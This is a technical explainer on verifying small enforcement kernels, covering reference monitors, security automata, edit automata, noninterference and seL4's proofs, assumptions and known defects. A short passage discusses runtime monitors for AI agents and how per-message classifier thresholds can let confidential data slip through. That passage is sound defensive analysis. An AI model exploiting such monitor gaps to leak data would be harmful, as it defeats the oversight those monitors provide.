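# Verifying a small enforcement kernel instead of specifying a whole application

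## The idea and the terms it needs

Some software is too complex for anyone to specify in full. Engineers can still obtain mathematical guarantees about a system that contains such software by having a small piece of code control everything the rest can reach, then specifying and verifying only that piece. This controlling code has taken many forms since the 1970s, including operating-system kernels, sandboxes for web code, browser cores, and safety monitors for vehicle controllers. The term *enforcement kernel* covers all of them. The remaining code, for which nobody has written or proved a specification of correct behaviour, is the *unspecified part* of the system.

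The camera software on an unmanned aircraft sets the exposure, compresses video, identifies objects on the ground and runs the drivers that came with the hardware. Nobody can list the right output for every scene it might record, but the rule that it must never command the rotors fits on one line. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which describes a project that hardened an autonomous helicopter against cyberattack, includes a requirement of this form for the project's research quadcopter: untrusted payload software must not influence how the vehicle flies.

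A similar case is a web page renderer, the part of a browser that turns a page's text, scripts and images into a picture on the screen. A full description of its correct behaviour would have to cover every page anyone might write. But a renderer showing one site must never read another site's cookies, the small records a site uses to recognise returning visitors. Jang, Tatlock and Lerner built a browser that enforces a rule of this kind, described in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*. Both prohibitions concern only what crosses the edge of a component, so code placed there can enforce them without any logic for exposure times or page layout.

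### Specification, proof and trust

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. For example, "A tab receives only the cookies of its own domain" becomes a specification once someone defines "tab", "receives" and "domain" in logic.

A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, in which another program, the proof checker, has verified every step. For example, a proof that a sorting routine puts its output in order covers every possible input list, whereas a test covers only the lists somebody tried. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle/HOL, which are both common in this field. Jang and colleagues point out that a sceptic then has to trust only the checker, a very small program that its users have tested extensively.

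*Functional correctness* is the property that every behaviour of the code is one its specification allows. If the specification of a function is "return the largest number in the list", no list may lead the code to return anything else, or to crash. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, puts it as a containment of sets. Write B(code) for everything the code can do and B(spec) for everything the specification allows; functional correctness is then

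B(code) ⊆ B(spec).

This is useful because any property that holds of every behaviour in B(spec) also holds of every behaviour of the code, so people can reason about the specification, which is shorter, instead of the code. This works for prohibitions on single runs, such as "never writes outside its own memory". It does not automatically work for secrecy, which depends on comparing one run with another. Klein lists strict secrecy of data among the things that functional correctness alone does not imply.

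Functional correctness also doesn't make the specification a good one. If a lock's specification allows any key to open it, code that does so is correct. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that the gap between a specification and what people expect of the system never closes completely, because those expectations are informal and a proof can't cover them. People can narrow the gap by proving specific further properties of the specification.

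The *trusted computing base* for a property is everything that must work correctly for that property to hold. In *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components*, Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone give the example of a game on a smartphone. If something isolates the game from the calling software, the game is outside the trusted computing base for reliable phone calls. The calling software and whatever isolates the game are inside it. The same game might well be inside the base for another property, such as the safety of the player's saved scores.

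Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, defines a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves. Although "trusted" sounds like praise, a badly written driver that can overwrite the kernel's memory is trusted in this sense. The trusted base usually extends beyond the software under study. For the first proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, Klein had to assume that the compiler, linker, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct.

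### The reference monitor

The idea of concentrating enforcement in one small place goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, it had mostly protected each computer from outsiders and cleared every user for the most secret material on it. The study reports the conclusions of a panel that had to plan for a harder case, a hostile user who is allowed to log in and can write and run his own programs.

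Testing could not show that a system would withstand such a user. Commercial systems had faced "tiger teams", groups who tried to break in, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson observed that when a team finds no way in, the system's security is still unknown.

The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table M with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, a device, a program), and a set of rights such as "read" or "write" in each cell. An attempt by subject s to exercise right r on object o goes ahead exactly when

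r ∈ M[s, o].

The table is the *policy*, the set of rules kept separate from the monitor's code. An administrator can change the policy without changing the monitor, and the monitor needs no information about what the subjects are for.

Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the checks are worth nothing.
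- It must run on every reference, including those the operating system makes. Any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security apparatus, and must then be tamper-proof and small itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, met none of the requirements. The hardware had a bounds register that kept a user's program inside its own memory, which is a crude reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the bounds check switched off, so the mechanism did not run on every reference. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. It was not tamperproof either,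 since several teams had already broken in.

The limit on size makes proof feasible, and in the study's second volume Anderson treats "small enough" as equivalent to "capable of being proved correct". Operating systems of the time ran almost entirely with full privilege. An error anywhere could give away control of the whole machine, so all of their 100,000 or more instructions had to be correct. The panel favoured hardware that gives each running program a table of descriptors, entries that determine what the program may refer to. Most of the operating system could then run with no more rights than the user it was serving. Only the code that records who may do what, changes those records, and manages the descriptor tables would keep full privilege. The panel expected that only this fraction of the system would need to be shown to be correct.

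According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so shrinking the specification reduces the effort more than proportionally. By this rough rule, proving a whole system with a specification of size n takes effort of about n². If the system is split into k equal modules and each is proved separately, the total is k × (n/k)², or n²/k. Heiser calls even this reduction highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. If one module can enforce the property and the others need no specification, the effort falls to (n/k)², or n²/k². With a hundred modules, proving each one separately would take a hundredth of the effort of proving the whole system in one piece, and proving only the enforcing module would take a ten-thousandth. Real systems do not divide so neatly, and this estimate leaves out the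 work of designing a system in which one module is enough.

Anderson also stated what the monitor depends on. Something else must have identified the user correctly, guards and locks must protect the equipment, the communication lines must be safe, and the hardware must work. Somebody must also either certify that the compiler contains no hidden trapdoor or check its output independently. All of these are in the trusted computing base, however small the monitor is.

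### The argument in four steps

Every system built around an enforcement kernel relies on much the same argument. Its designers choose a property, divide the system so that only one part can violate it, prove that this part doesn't, and state what follows for the whole system. One example, used by both Klein and Andronick et al., is a device that connects one person's terminal to either of two classified networks, A and B, but only to one at a time. The device needs network drivers, routing code and a web server, and its designers took these from Linux, whose kernel alone has millions of lines of code.

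The chosen property is that no data may pass through the device between A and B in either direction. This doesn't cover much of what the owner cares about. For example, the device has to switch networks within a second or two or nobody will use it, but Klein leaves that requirement out of the security analysis because a slow switch doesn't leak data.

The design divides the system into components that run on the seL4 kernel. Each component can touch only the objects for which it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the holder's rights over it. The router, a full copy of Linux, holds capabilities for the terminal's network card and for the card of either A or B, never both. A separate program of about 1,500 lines, the router manager, switches between the networks. It deletes the running router, wipes the memory the router used, clears the terminal's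 card and starts a fresh router attached to the other network. Only the manager has access to both networks at once. The capabilities therefore show that only the manager and the kernel, just under 9,000 lines together, could break the rule.

Verifying the trusted part takes two proofs. The first must show that the division is sound, meaning that the untrusted components cannot violate the property whatever code they contain. Andronick and colleagues model each untrusted component as able to perform any sequence of actions that its capabilities permit. They mark network A's card as contaminated, and the mark spreads to anything that reads from a contaminated component or that a contaminated component writes to. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the modelled system can never reach a state in which network B's card carries the mark. The second proof must show that the manager and the kernel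 behave as the model assumes. When they published, Andronick and colleagues had not yet verified the manager's code or finished linking the kernel's specification to the model, so they had not yet proved the property for the running device.

Together, the two proofs would show that no component of the device, including Linux, can carry data from one network to the other by reading and writing. This conclusion would depend on the hardware, the compiler and the boot code working correctly, and on the user's terminal not passing on data it received earlier. It would not cover timing channels, in which one component signals to another by how long it takes to do something. It also would not show that the router forwards any packets, because the theorem would still hold if Linux dropped them all.

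In general form, with K for the enforcement kernel, T for the trusted components, U for the unspecified part and P for the property, the conclusion is

for every U, the system made of K, T and U satisfies P.

The theorem covers every U, and its proof doesn't depend on U's code. U's owner can therefore replace U with a new version or a different program, and the theorem still holds as long as U's capabilities stay the same.

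The approach matters more when AI systems write code faster than people can specify or review it, because a theorem that holds for every U also holds for code that no person has read. People can then focus on the kernel, the trusted components and the choice of P, and that work need not grow in proportion to the amount of generated code.

The argument is most likely to fail at the division. Suppose the owner of the aircraft wants a guarantee that the camera software always identifies the right building. No arrangement of capabilities can provide it, because capabilities only control what the software can access, and this property depends on what the software computes. Under Klein's rule, if the analysis must constrain a component's behaviour beyond what the kernel enforces, that component is trusted, and someone has to specify and verify it.

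## Which properties can be enforced on code nobody has specified

Functional correctness concerns one particular program. For an application A whose specification allows the set of behaviours S, it is the theorem

B(A) ⊆ S.

The theorem for an enforcement kernel covers every program that might run on the kernel. With K[U] for the kernel K, including any trusted components, running with U as the unspecified part, it is

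for every program U, B(K[U]) ⊆ P.

A proof about K[U] starts with "let U be any program", so it can use only facts that are true of every program. The proof therefore does not require a specification of U.

Requiring P to hold for every program U also restricts what P can be. P must hold even if an attacker wrote U after reading K's source code, and even if U does nothing. An idle program answers no requests and recognises no buildings, so P can't require any useful work unless K can do that work itself.

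### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a large family of enforcement mechanisms can enforce. These mechanisms monitor a program as it runs and terminate it if the next step would violate the policy. The family includes reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls, which can observe only the current run up to the present step. It excludes compilers and theorem provers, which examine the program's text and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs.

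Schneider derived three conditions on the policy from these limits. Whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone, because the monitor cannot observe any others. A run that violates the policy must remain in violation however it continues. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a violating run proceed in case a later step repaired it, and the program might stop before reaching that step. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could not act on it.

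A policy that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. Informally, it requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing happens at a definite point in the run. In symbols, let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. P is a safety property if, whenever σ violates P,

there is an i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also violates P.

"The program never writes outside its own memory" is a safety property because nothing that happens after the first outside write can undo the violation. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

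Safety properties also allow a monitor to be stricter than the policy requires, because removing runs from a program never makes it violate one. At the extreme, a monitor that lets nothing run enforces every safety property. Two monitors running together enforce both of their policies, so an owner can add a rule without reworking the old ones.

### A two-state monitor

Schneider's formal model of such a monitor is the *security automaton*. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the program step. Before each step, the monitor looks up the transition, allowing the step if there is one and terminating the program otherwise.

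Take the policy "no network send after reading the secret file". As a set of runs t, with t[i] for the i-th step, it is

{ t : there are no i < j such that t[i] reads the secret file and t[j] sends }.

An automaton with two states, here named Unread and Read, can enforce it:

| Current state | Program reads the secret file | Program sends to the network | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread (start) | move to Read | stay in Unread | stay in Unread |
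| Read | stay in Read | no transition, so stop | stay in Read |

Consider three short runs:

- The program sends a status report, reads the secret file and counts its lines. The automaton is still in Unread at the send, moves to Read at the second step and stays there. The whole run goes ahead.
- The program reads the secret file, copies it to a temporary file and tries to send the copy. The automaton is in Read when the send comes up, finds no transition and stops the program. Nothing leaves the machine.
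- The program reads the secret file, closes it and tries to send the time of day. The monitor stops this program too, although the message contains no secret.

The table works for every U because it has no entry for what the program is computing. That omission also caused the unnecessary stop in the last run, since the monitor can't detect whether a message depends on the file and has to block them all. Current monitors for AI agents use finer versions of this policy. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches sensitivity labels to individual files, so an agent can copy a secret file and still upload an unrelated public one.

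The guarantee holds only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, some obvious and others buried deep inside the program. If the designer forgets that looking up a web address also sends a message, the automaton will work as designed while the secret leaves through the lookup. The program must also be unable to write to the automaton's state, which is Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

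The monitor must also be able to prevent the bad step, and for some safety properties it can't. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is ten execution steps instead, stopping the program also stops the count, so the monitor can enforce the policy. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory to cover such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

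Checking every machine instruction this way would be slow, but the monitor can skip any step that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. Schneider points out that memory-protection hardware already filters steps this way. It lets ordinary memory references proceed and traps into the kernel only on exceptional ones.

### Missing answers and wrong answers

"Every request is eventually answered" is a different kind of requirement. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write it as a condition on a run t: for every request t[i], there is some j > i such that t[j] completes the response to it.

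A server that has left a request unanswered for a million steps hasn't yet violated the requirement to answer it, because the answer might come at the next step. This is true after any number of steps, so waiting longer never gives a monitor a reason to stop the server, and stopping it would guarantee that the answer never comes. Requirements like this are *liveness properties*, meaning that something good must eventually happen and any finite run can still be continued so that it does. Every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a monitor can often enforce the safety part of what an owner wants but not the rest.

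Adding a deadline makes the requirement enforceable but doesn't guarantee an answer. "Every request is answered within 1,000 steps" rules out a definite bad event, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping the server at step 999, which leaves the user without an answer. In Schneider's commercial example, a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can still keep the money and stop.

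"The answer is correct" can't be enforced on unspecified code for another reason. Sending a wrong answer happens at a definite step, so "the program never sends a wrong answer" is a safety property. But to enforce it, the automaton needs a test that separates correct answers from wrong ones, and Schneider requires every such test to be computable. Writing that test amounts to specifying the application, which the enforcement kernel was supposed to make unnecessary, and nobody knows how to write one for the camera software that identifies buildings.

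There are exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a program outputs two factors of a large number, a monitor can multiply them and compare the product with the original number, regardless of how the program found them. Replacing an exact test with a statistical classifier gives a weaker result. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier assigns one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. A monitor with a 50% cut-off for each message treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one is confidential may be well above 50%.

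### Monitors that change what the program does

A monitor can respond to a violation without terminating the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that sit between a program and the outside world and rewrite the program's stream of actions. An *edit automaton* can pass an action on, drop it, insert actions of its own, or halt the program.

Ligatti and colleagues call such a monitor *sound* if all externally visible behavior obeys the policy, and *transparent* if a run that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. Transparency makes enforcement useful, because a monitor could be sound just by discarding all the program's actions and outputting a fixed harmless sequence.

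The strictest form of transparency requires the monitor to work in lockstep, releasing each action of a run that obeys the policy before it examines the next. If programs may perform any actions in any order, edit automata that meet this requirement can enforce exactly the safety properties, so the ability to drop and insert actions does not extend what they can enforce.

For example, a shop's policy might be that whoever takes apples must pay for them, before or after taking them. If a program takes apples before paying and the monitor allows it, the program may stop without paying, and the shop loses the apples. If the monitor blocks the action, it may spoil the run of a program that was about to pay. The monitor has no way to distinguish the two programs when the apples are taken, so no choice of edits is right for both.

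The monitor can avoid this difficulty if it may delay actions. It holds back "take" until "pay" arrives, then releases both together. If "pay" never arrives, "take" never reaches the shop. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any property of finite runs this way, provided that a computer can test whether a given run obeys the property. The automaton stores the program's actions until the run so far obeys the property, then releases them.

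This is a large gain in theory, but many programs can't tolerate the delay. A program that reads a file needs the contents before it can continue. If the monitor holds back the read until some later action justifies it, the program never reaches that action because it is still waiting for the data. The theorem also covers only runs that end, while servers are usually meant to run indefinitely. And a monitor can't insert an action that requires content it can't produce, such as a password it doesn't have.

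The same limit applies to answers. A monitor could guarantee that every request gets a reply by sending "service unavailable" whenever a request has waited too long. That reply comes from the monitor's own code, which somebody has specified, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that U will ever produce a useful answer.

A monitor can also enforce more policies if programs are restricted before they run. Ligatti and colleagues describe a policy that a program must have closed all its open files by the time it exits. A run that has just opened a file violates this policy but can still satisfy it later, so the policy isn't a safety property. If a tool has already inserted a "close" at every exit of the program, a monitor can let the run continue because the files will be closed before it ends. The theorem then covers every U that has passed through the tool, and the tool becomes part of the trusted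 computing base.

### Secrecy is a comparison between runs

However freely a monitor edits a run, it can't see the runs that did not happen, and secrecy depends on them. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition, *noninterference*. As SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains it, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards. For users with high and low security clearance, this means that one could delete every command from the high users and the low users would notice no difference. Clarkson and Schneider write the condition for a deterministic system, with T for the set of all its runs:

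for every t in T there is a t′ in T that has no high inputs and the same low events as t.

Suppose Alice has high clearance and either issues a command or doesn't. Bob has low clearance and sees a lamp that is on or off. There are four conceivable runs:

- no command, lamp off
- no command, lamp on
- command, lamp off
- command, lamp on

A system whose lamp is always off can produce two of these runs, and a system whose lamp is always on can produce the other two. Bob learns nothing about Alice from either system. A third system leaks information because its lamp is on exactly when Alice has issued a command. Its two runs are "no command, lamp off" and "command, lamp on", and each also occurs in one of the harmless systems. A rule about single runs that accepts both harmless systems must accept all four runs, so it also accepts the leaky system. Such a rule therefore cannot express noninterference,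 and a monitor that watches only one run cannot detect the leak.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs, T. The system satisfies an ordinary property P if every run is acceptable, or T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Secrecy is one example. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is another, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds knowledge and robustness as examples, and surveys the logics developed over the past decade to state such requirements precisely.

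A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a safety property that is stricter than noninterference. The two-state automaton does this by blocking every send after the program reads the file, since the program doesn't have the secret before then. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way, and as a result they also block some harmless actions, such as sending the message with the time of day.

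To guarantee noninterference itself, people have to prove it of the kernel before the system runs. A proof works from K's code, so it can cover all the runs of K[U] together. One method is *self-composition*, which treats two copies of the system as a single system. Both copies receive the same inputs from Bob, while Alice's commands may differ. Noninterference then becomes an ordinary property of the pair, that the two copies always look the same to Bob. To prove it, one shows that they look the same at the start and that every step preserves this. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how to do this with existing tools for checking high-level designs of industrial systems. Alice's and Bob's programs can remain arbitrary, as long as the kernel and hardware let nothing of Alice's affect what Bob sees.

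A security policy proved for the kernel's specification may not hold for the kernel's code. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a system output any of 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. But the specification also permits code that always outputs the secret bit. This code is functionally correct, because B(code) ⊆ B(spec), yet it reveals the secret every time.

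One remedy is to require that any two runs of the specification that look the same to Bob at the start continue to look the same to him. If every pair of the specification's runs passes this test, so does every pair of the code's runs, because the code's runs are a subset of the specification's. The specification with the open choice fails the test, because Bob could see 0 in one run and 1 in another. Its author would have to settle every choice that Bob can observe before attempting the proof.

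Most real systems also need some information to flow. An encryption device has to send messages from its private side to a public network, but only after encrypting them. The private side may affect the encryption program, and the encryption program may affect the network, but the private side must not affect the network directly. Goguen and Meseguer's definition does not handle such *intransitive* policies. Rushby extended the definition to cover them in a 1992 report for SRI, and Reid, in his notes on *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, regards this as the accepted extension. A kernel that satisfies the extended definition guarantees that private data can reach the network only through the encryption program. Whether that program encrypts the data depends on its own code, so it is a trusted component.

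## Separation kernels and the proof of seL4

Engineers could build an encryption device out of three separate boxes, with the encrypting box wired between the private box and the public one. The private box's only wire would lead to the encrypting box, so its data couldn't bypass the encryption, whatever its software did. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed what he called a *separation kernel*, which gives the same assurance on a single processor. Each program runs in its own partition, which from the inside is indistinguishable from a separate machine, and partitions can communicate only over lines that the designer has declared.

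The separation kernel was a response to a problem with the military kernels of the time, which enforced one rule over the whole machine: information could flow from a lower classification to a higher one but never back. A program that managed the printer queue could not work under this rule. It needed the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the kernel then would not let it delete a less secret file after printing it. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, so a proof about the kernel no longer showed that the system was secure. The ACCAT Guard, a device that passed messages between a secret system and a less secret one, had to send messages both ways on a kernel that allowed only one direction. Verifying its exempted programs took far more resources than its developers had planned.

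A separation kernel contains no rule about classifications, so no program needs an exemption. The printer program runs in its own partition, enforces its own rules and has no special privileges. Rushby and Randell (1983) later argued that keeping components apart and controlling what passes between them are different jobs that should have different mechanisms.

Even in the encryption device, some software outside the kernel needs verification. The two sides have to exchange packet headers unencrypted, so a second line bypasses the encryption. Rushby put a small program, the censor, on this line to check that everything passing through looks like a header. The software on the private side is too large to verify, but only the kernel and the censor have to be correct. The guarantee on this line is weaker, because a malicious program could still hide a little data in well-formed headers, and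 the censor only limits how fast it could do so.

A kernel of this kind already existed in the Secure User Environment, built at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England. It ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each program a fixed area of memory and permanently assigned each device to one program. It did no scheduling, so a program kept the processor until it yielded, and a program that never yielded would stop all the others from running. Its designers banned *direct memory access* (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor's protection hardware.

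### Proving that no other channel exists

Proving that two partitions can't communicate at all is easier than proving that they can communicate only over permitted lines. Rushby reduced the harder problem to the easier one by "cutting" the permitted lines. In software, a line from A to B is a shared object X that A can write and B can read. Cutting it means replacing X with X₁ wherever A refers to it and with X₂ wherever B does. If one can then prove that A and B are completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them.

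To define isolation, take two partitions, Red and Black. Let red(s) be what Red can perceive of the machine's state s, and black(s) what Black can perceive. Suppose the kernel performs an operation for Red that takes the machine from s to s′. Rushby requires

red(s′) = op(red(s)) and black(s′) = black(s),

where op is an operation on Red's imaginary private machine. Red sees what it would have seen on that machine, and Black sees no change. Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of what runs next. For example, activity by Black's devices must not change red(s), and the next operation performed for Red must depend only on red(s).

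These conditions compare the state visible to each partition, which matters when the kernel switches from Red to Black and has to save Red's registers and load Black's. Rushby's conditions accept this harmless switch, while the usual method of the time would reject it because it banned code acting for Red from touching Black's data. The conditions also don't depend on which programs Red and Black run, so a proof of them covers every program.

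Even a small kernel may have serious flaws if its code hasn't been proved correct. A *microkernel* contains only the code that must run with full privilege, leaving drivers and file systems to run as ordinary programs. Heiser points out that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. seL4 is the first microkernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct.

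### How seL4 controls access

Rushby's example kernel had a fixed set of partitions. seL4 is more general and provides objects from which a designer can build partitions and lines:

- A *thread* is a running sequence of instructions. The kernel keeps a record of its registers and of whether it is ready to run.
- An *address space* is the memory a thread can reach. It consists of page tables, which the processor consults when the thread uses memory.
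- An *endpoint* is a meeting point where one thread can send a message and another can receive it.

A program can use these objects only through capabilities. The kernel stores each thread's capabilities in a table in kernel memory, and the thread refers to them by their position in that table. The thread can't write to the table directly, so it can't forge a capability. Whoever handed out a capability can revoke it.

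Capabilities prevent an attack called the *confused deputy*. Suppose a logging service is allowed to write to every log file, and its clients name the file to use. A client with no access to the audit log can name that file, and the service will overwrite it using its own rights. If clients must instead hand over a capability for the file, this client can't direct the service to the audit log, because it has no capability for it. According to Heiser, whose group created seL4, all other verified kernels control access with lists of permissions and are open to this attack.

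seL4 also leaves memory management to the programs. At startup it gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which can divide the memory among others. A program that wants a new thread or page table must supply memory of its own, which the kernel then converts into the requested object. One program therefore can't use up the kernel's memory and leave none for the rest.

### What a message can change

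Suppose an attacker has taken over component A. Its only link to component B is the right to send to an endpoint from which B receives. A message then takes three steps:

1. A prepares the message and asks the kernel to send it, giving the position of the endpoint's capability in A's table.
2. The kernel looks up that position and checks for the send right. If A gave the wrong position, the kernel refuses the request.
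3. If B is waiting for a message, the kernel copies the message into B's message buffer and marks B as ready to run. Otherwise A normally waits until B is ready.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that A can change only its own state, B's thread state and B's message buffer, not the rest of B's memory or any other component. A also can't pass B a capability, because that requires a separate "grant" right.

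A can still put anything in the message. If B controls a motor and obeys every message that reads "full speed", the attacker can run the motor without breaking any rule that seL4 enforces. To prevent this, B would have to check its messages, which makes it a trusted component. The send right also gives A some information about B, since A can find out whether B was ready to receive.

### What the security theorems state

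The security theorems describe access with a policy P, a set of triples (a, r, b), each meaning that component a may have right r over component b. In the example, P contains A's right to send to the endpoint and B's right to receive from it. Let auth(s) be the set of triples that the capabilities and kernel objects actually provide in state s.

*Authority confinement* is the property that no component ever gains a right outside the policy. For a suitable policy P and a starting state s₀ with auth(s₀) ⊆ P,

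auth(s) ⊆ P for every state s that the system can reach.

If P gives B no right to write to A's memory, B will never acquire one, whatever the components do. A designer can therefore study P, which stays fixed, instead of following thousands of capabilities as they change.

*Integrity* limits what a component can change. If the system moves from s to s′ while component a is running, then for every piece of data x,

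x has the same value in s and s′ unless P allows a to change x.

This includes changes the kernel makes at a's request, so a can't get around the limit with a system call.

*Confidentiality* limits what information a component can obtain. For seL4 it is formalised as intransitive noninterference, which means that information can flow from one component to another only where the policy permits. The confidentiality theorem needs a stricter setup than the integrity theorem. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, states in *seL4 Proofs* that confidentiality holds between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. The theorem therefore does not rule out leaks between threads in the same domain. It covers leaks through data stored in the kernel but not through timing.

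### From the policy to the machine code

These theorems are about seL4's abstract specification, and a processor runs machine code. Further proofs connect the two, so that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

The security proofs show that the specification enforces isolation, so nobody has to judge this by inspecting it. The functional correctness proof removes the C code from the trusted computing base, except for the parts it assumes to be correct. It also rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences. In the Isabelle proof assistant, the word "sorry" marks a claim that still lacks a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* gives 29 July 2009 as the day the team removed the last one. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, every C function the kernel calls has a proof or an explicit assumption,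 so the proof can't silently skip one.

Extending the proof to machine code removes the compiler and linker from the trusted base. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and C's rules are ambiguous enough that GCC might give a line a different meaning from the one the proof assumes. Verifying GCC would be a huge task, so an automatic tool checks the machine code that GCC produced for seL4 and proves that it behaves as the correctness proof assumes. This method, called *translation validation*, relies on several provers. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that two of them, Z3 and SONOLAR, don't offer the same assurance as Isabelle.

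Another proof covers the system's starting configuration. The security theorems apply only if the components start with the right capabilities, and a real system may have to set up tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. Developers can describe the intended configuration in a language called capDL, and a verified program creates it at startup. Where this proof is available, nobody has to trust the setup program, but someone still has to check the capDL description to make sure it describes the configuration they want.

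### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the proofs' assumptions. The table lists the main ones, along with the initial configuration, and what could happen if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts | Any guarantee can fail. For example, a cosmic ray can change a permission stored in memory. |
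| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | The kernel can mishandle the switch between programs and leave one program's data in a register that another can use. |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor can use out-of-date data or permissions, or the kernel can crash. |
| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel can start in a state that the theorems don't cover. |
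| The conditions for the kernel's own memory accesses are complete | The kernel can read or write the wrong memory. People judged these conditions complete, and the proof checker can't confirm it. |
| Devices with DMA are absent or well behaved | A device can overwrite the kernel or read another component's secrets. |
| The initial configuration matches the policy | A component can start with access that the designer meant to deny it, and the kernel will correctly enforce the wrong policy. |

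The proofs also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checks them correctly. The Foundation considers these two assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than those in the table.

DMA is hard to avoid in modern hardware. A network card, for instance, usually writes incoming packets straight into memory. If an untrusted copy of Linux controls the card and nothing else restricts the card, Linux can make it overwrite the kernel, even though Linux has no capability for that memory. The seL4 Foundation therefore says that drivers for such devices must have their own proofs. System designers can also contain the card with an IOMMU, a unit on many chips that limits which memory a device can reach. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the IOMMU among the features that no verified configuration takes into account.

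Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, argue that seL4's assumptions don't match real hardware. They describe a modern chip as a distributed system full of untrustworthy firmware, in which the processor running the kernel is only one part. On such a chip, assuming that the hardware works correctly means trusting a great deal of unverified software. They propose modeling the hardware formally and deriving from that model which software each part has to trust.

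### Failures outside the proofs

Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two defects that also affected verified configurations. In one of them, on 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough capabilities could map memory, remove the page table that made it reachable, and ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel did not check that the memory was still mapped, and the whole system crashed. The correctness proof missed the defect because it assumed that cache maintenance worked. The Foundation rated the defect critical, although systems built with its usual component tools did not give their components the necessary capabilities.

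In the other defect, the kernel failed to save and restore a processor register called PAR_EL1 when it switched between certain programs on Arm. With the right timing, one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. That breaks integrity as a user would understand it, but the integrity theorem was still valid because correct switching was one of its assumptions. The Foundation rated this defect medium.

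The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including the boot code. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the evidence includes hundreds of tests on every code change and more than a decade of deployment. Reviewers can therefore focus on the unverified code. According to the Foundation, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover for version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, and fixed further problems, a number of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

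### The state of the proofs in late 2026

Each proof of seL4 applies only to particular processors and build settings. The table shows the most that people have proved for each processor family.

| Processor family | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm 64-bit | Yes | Yes | No |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
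| Intel x86 64-bit | Yes | No | No |

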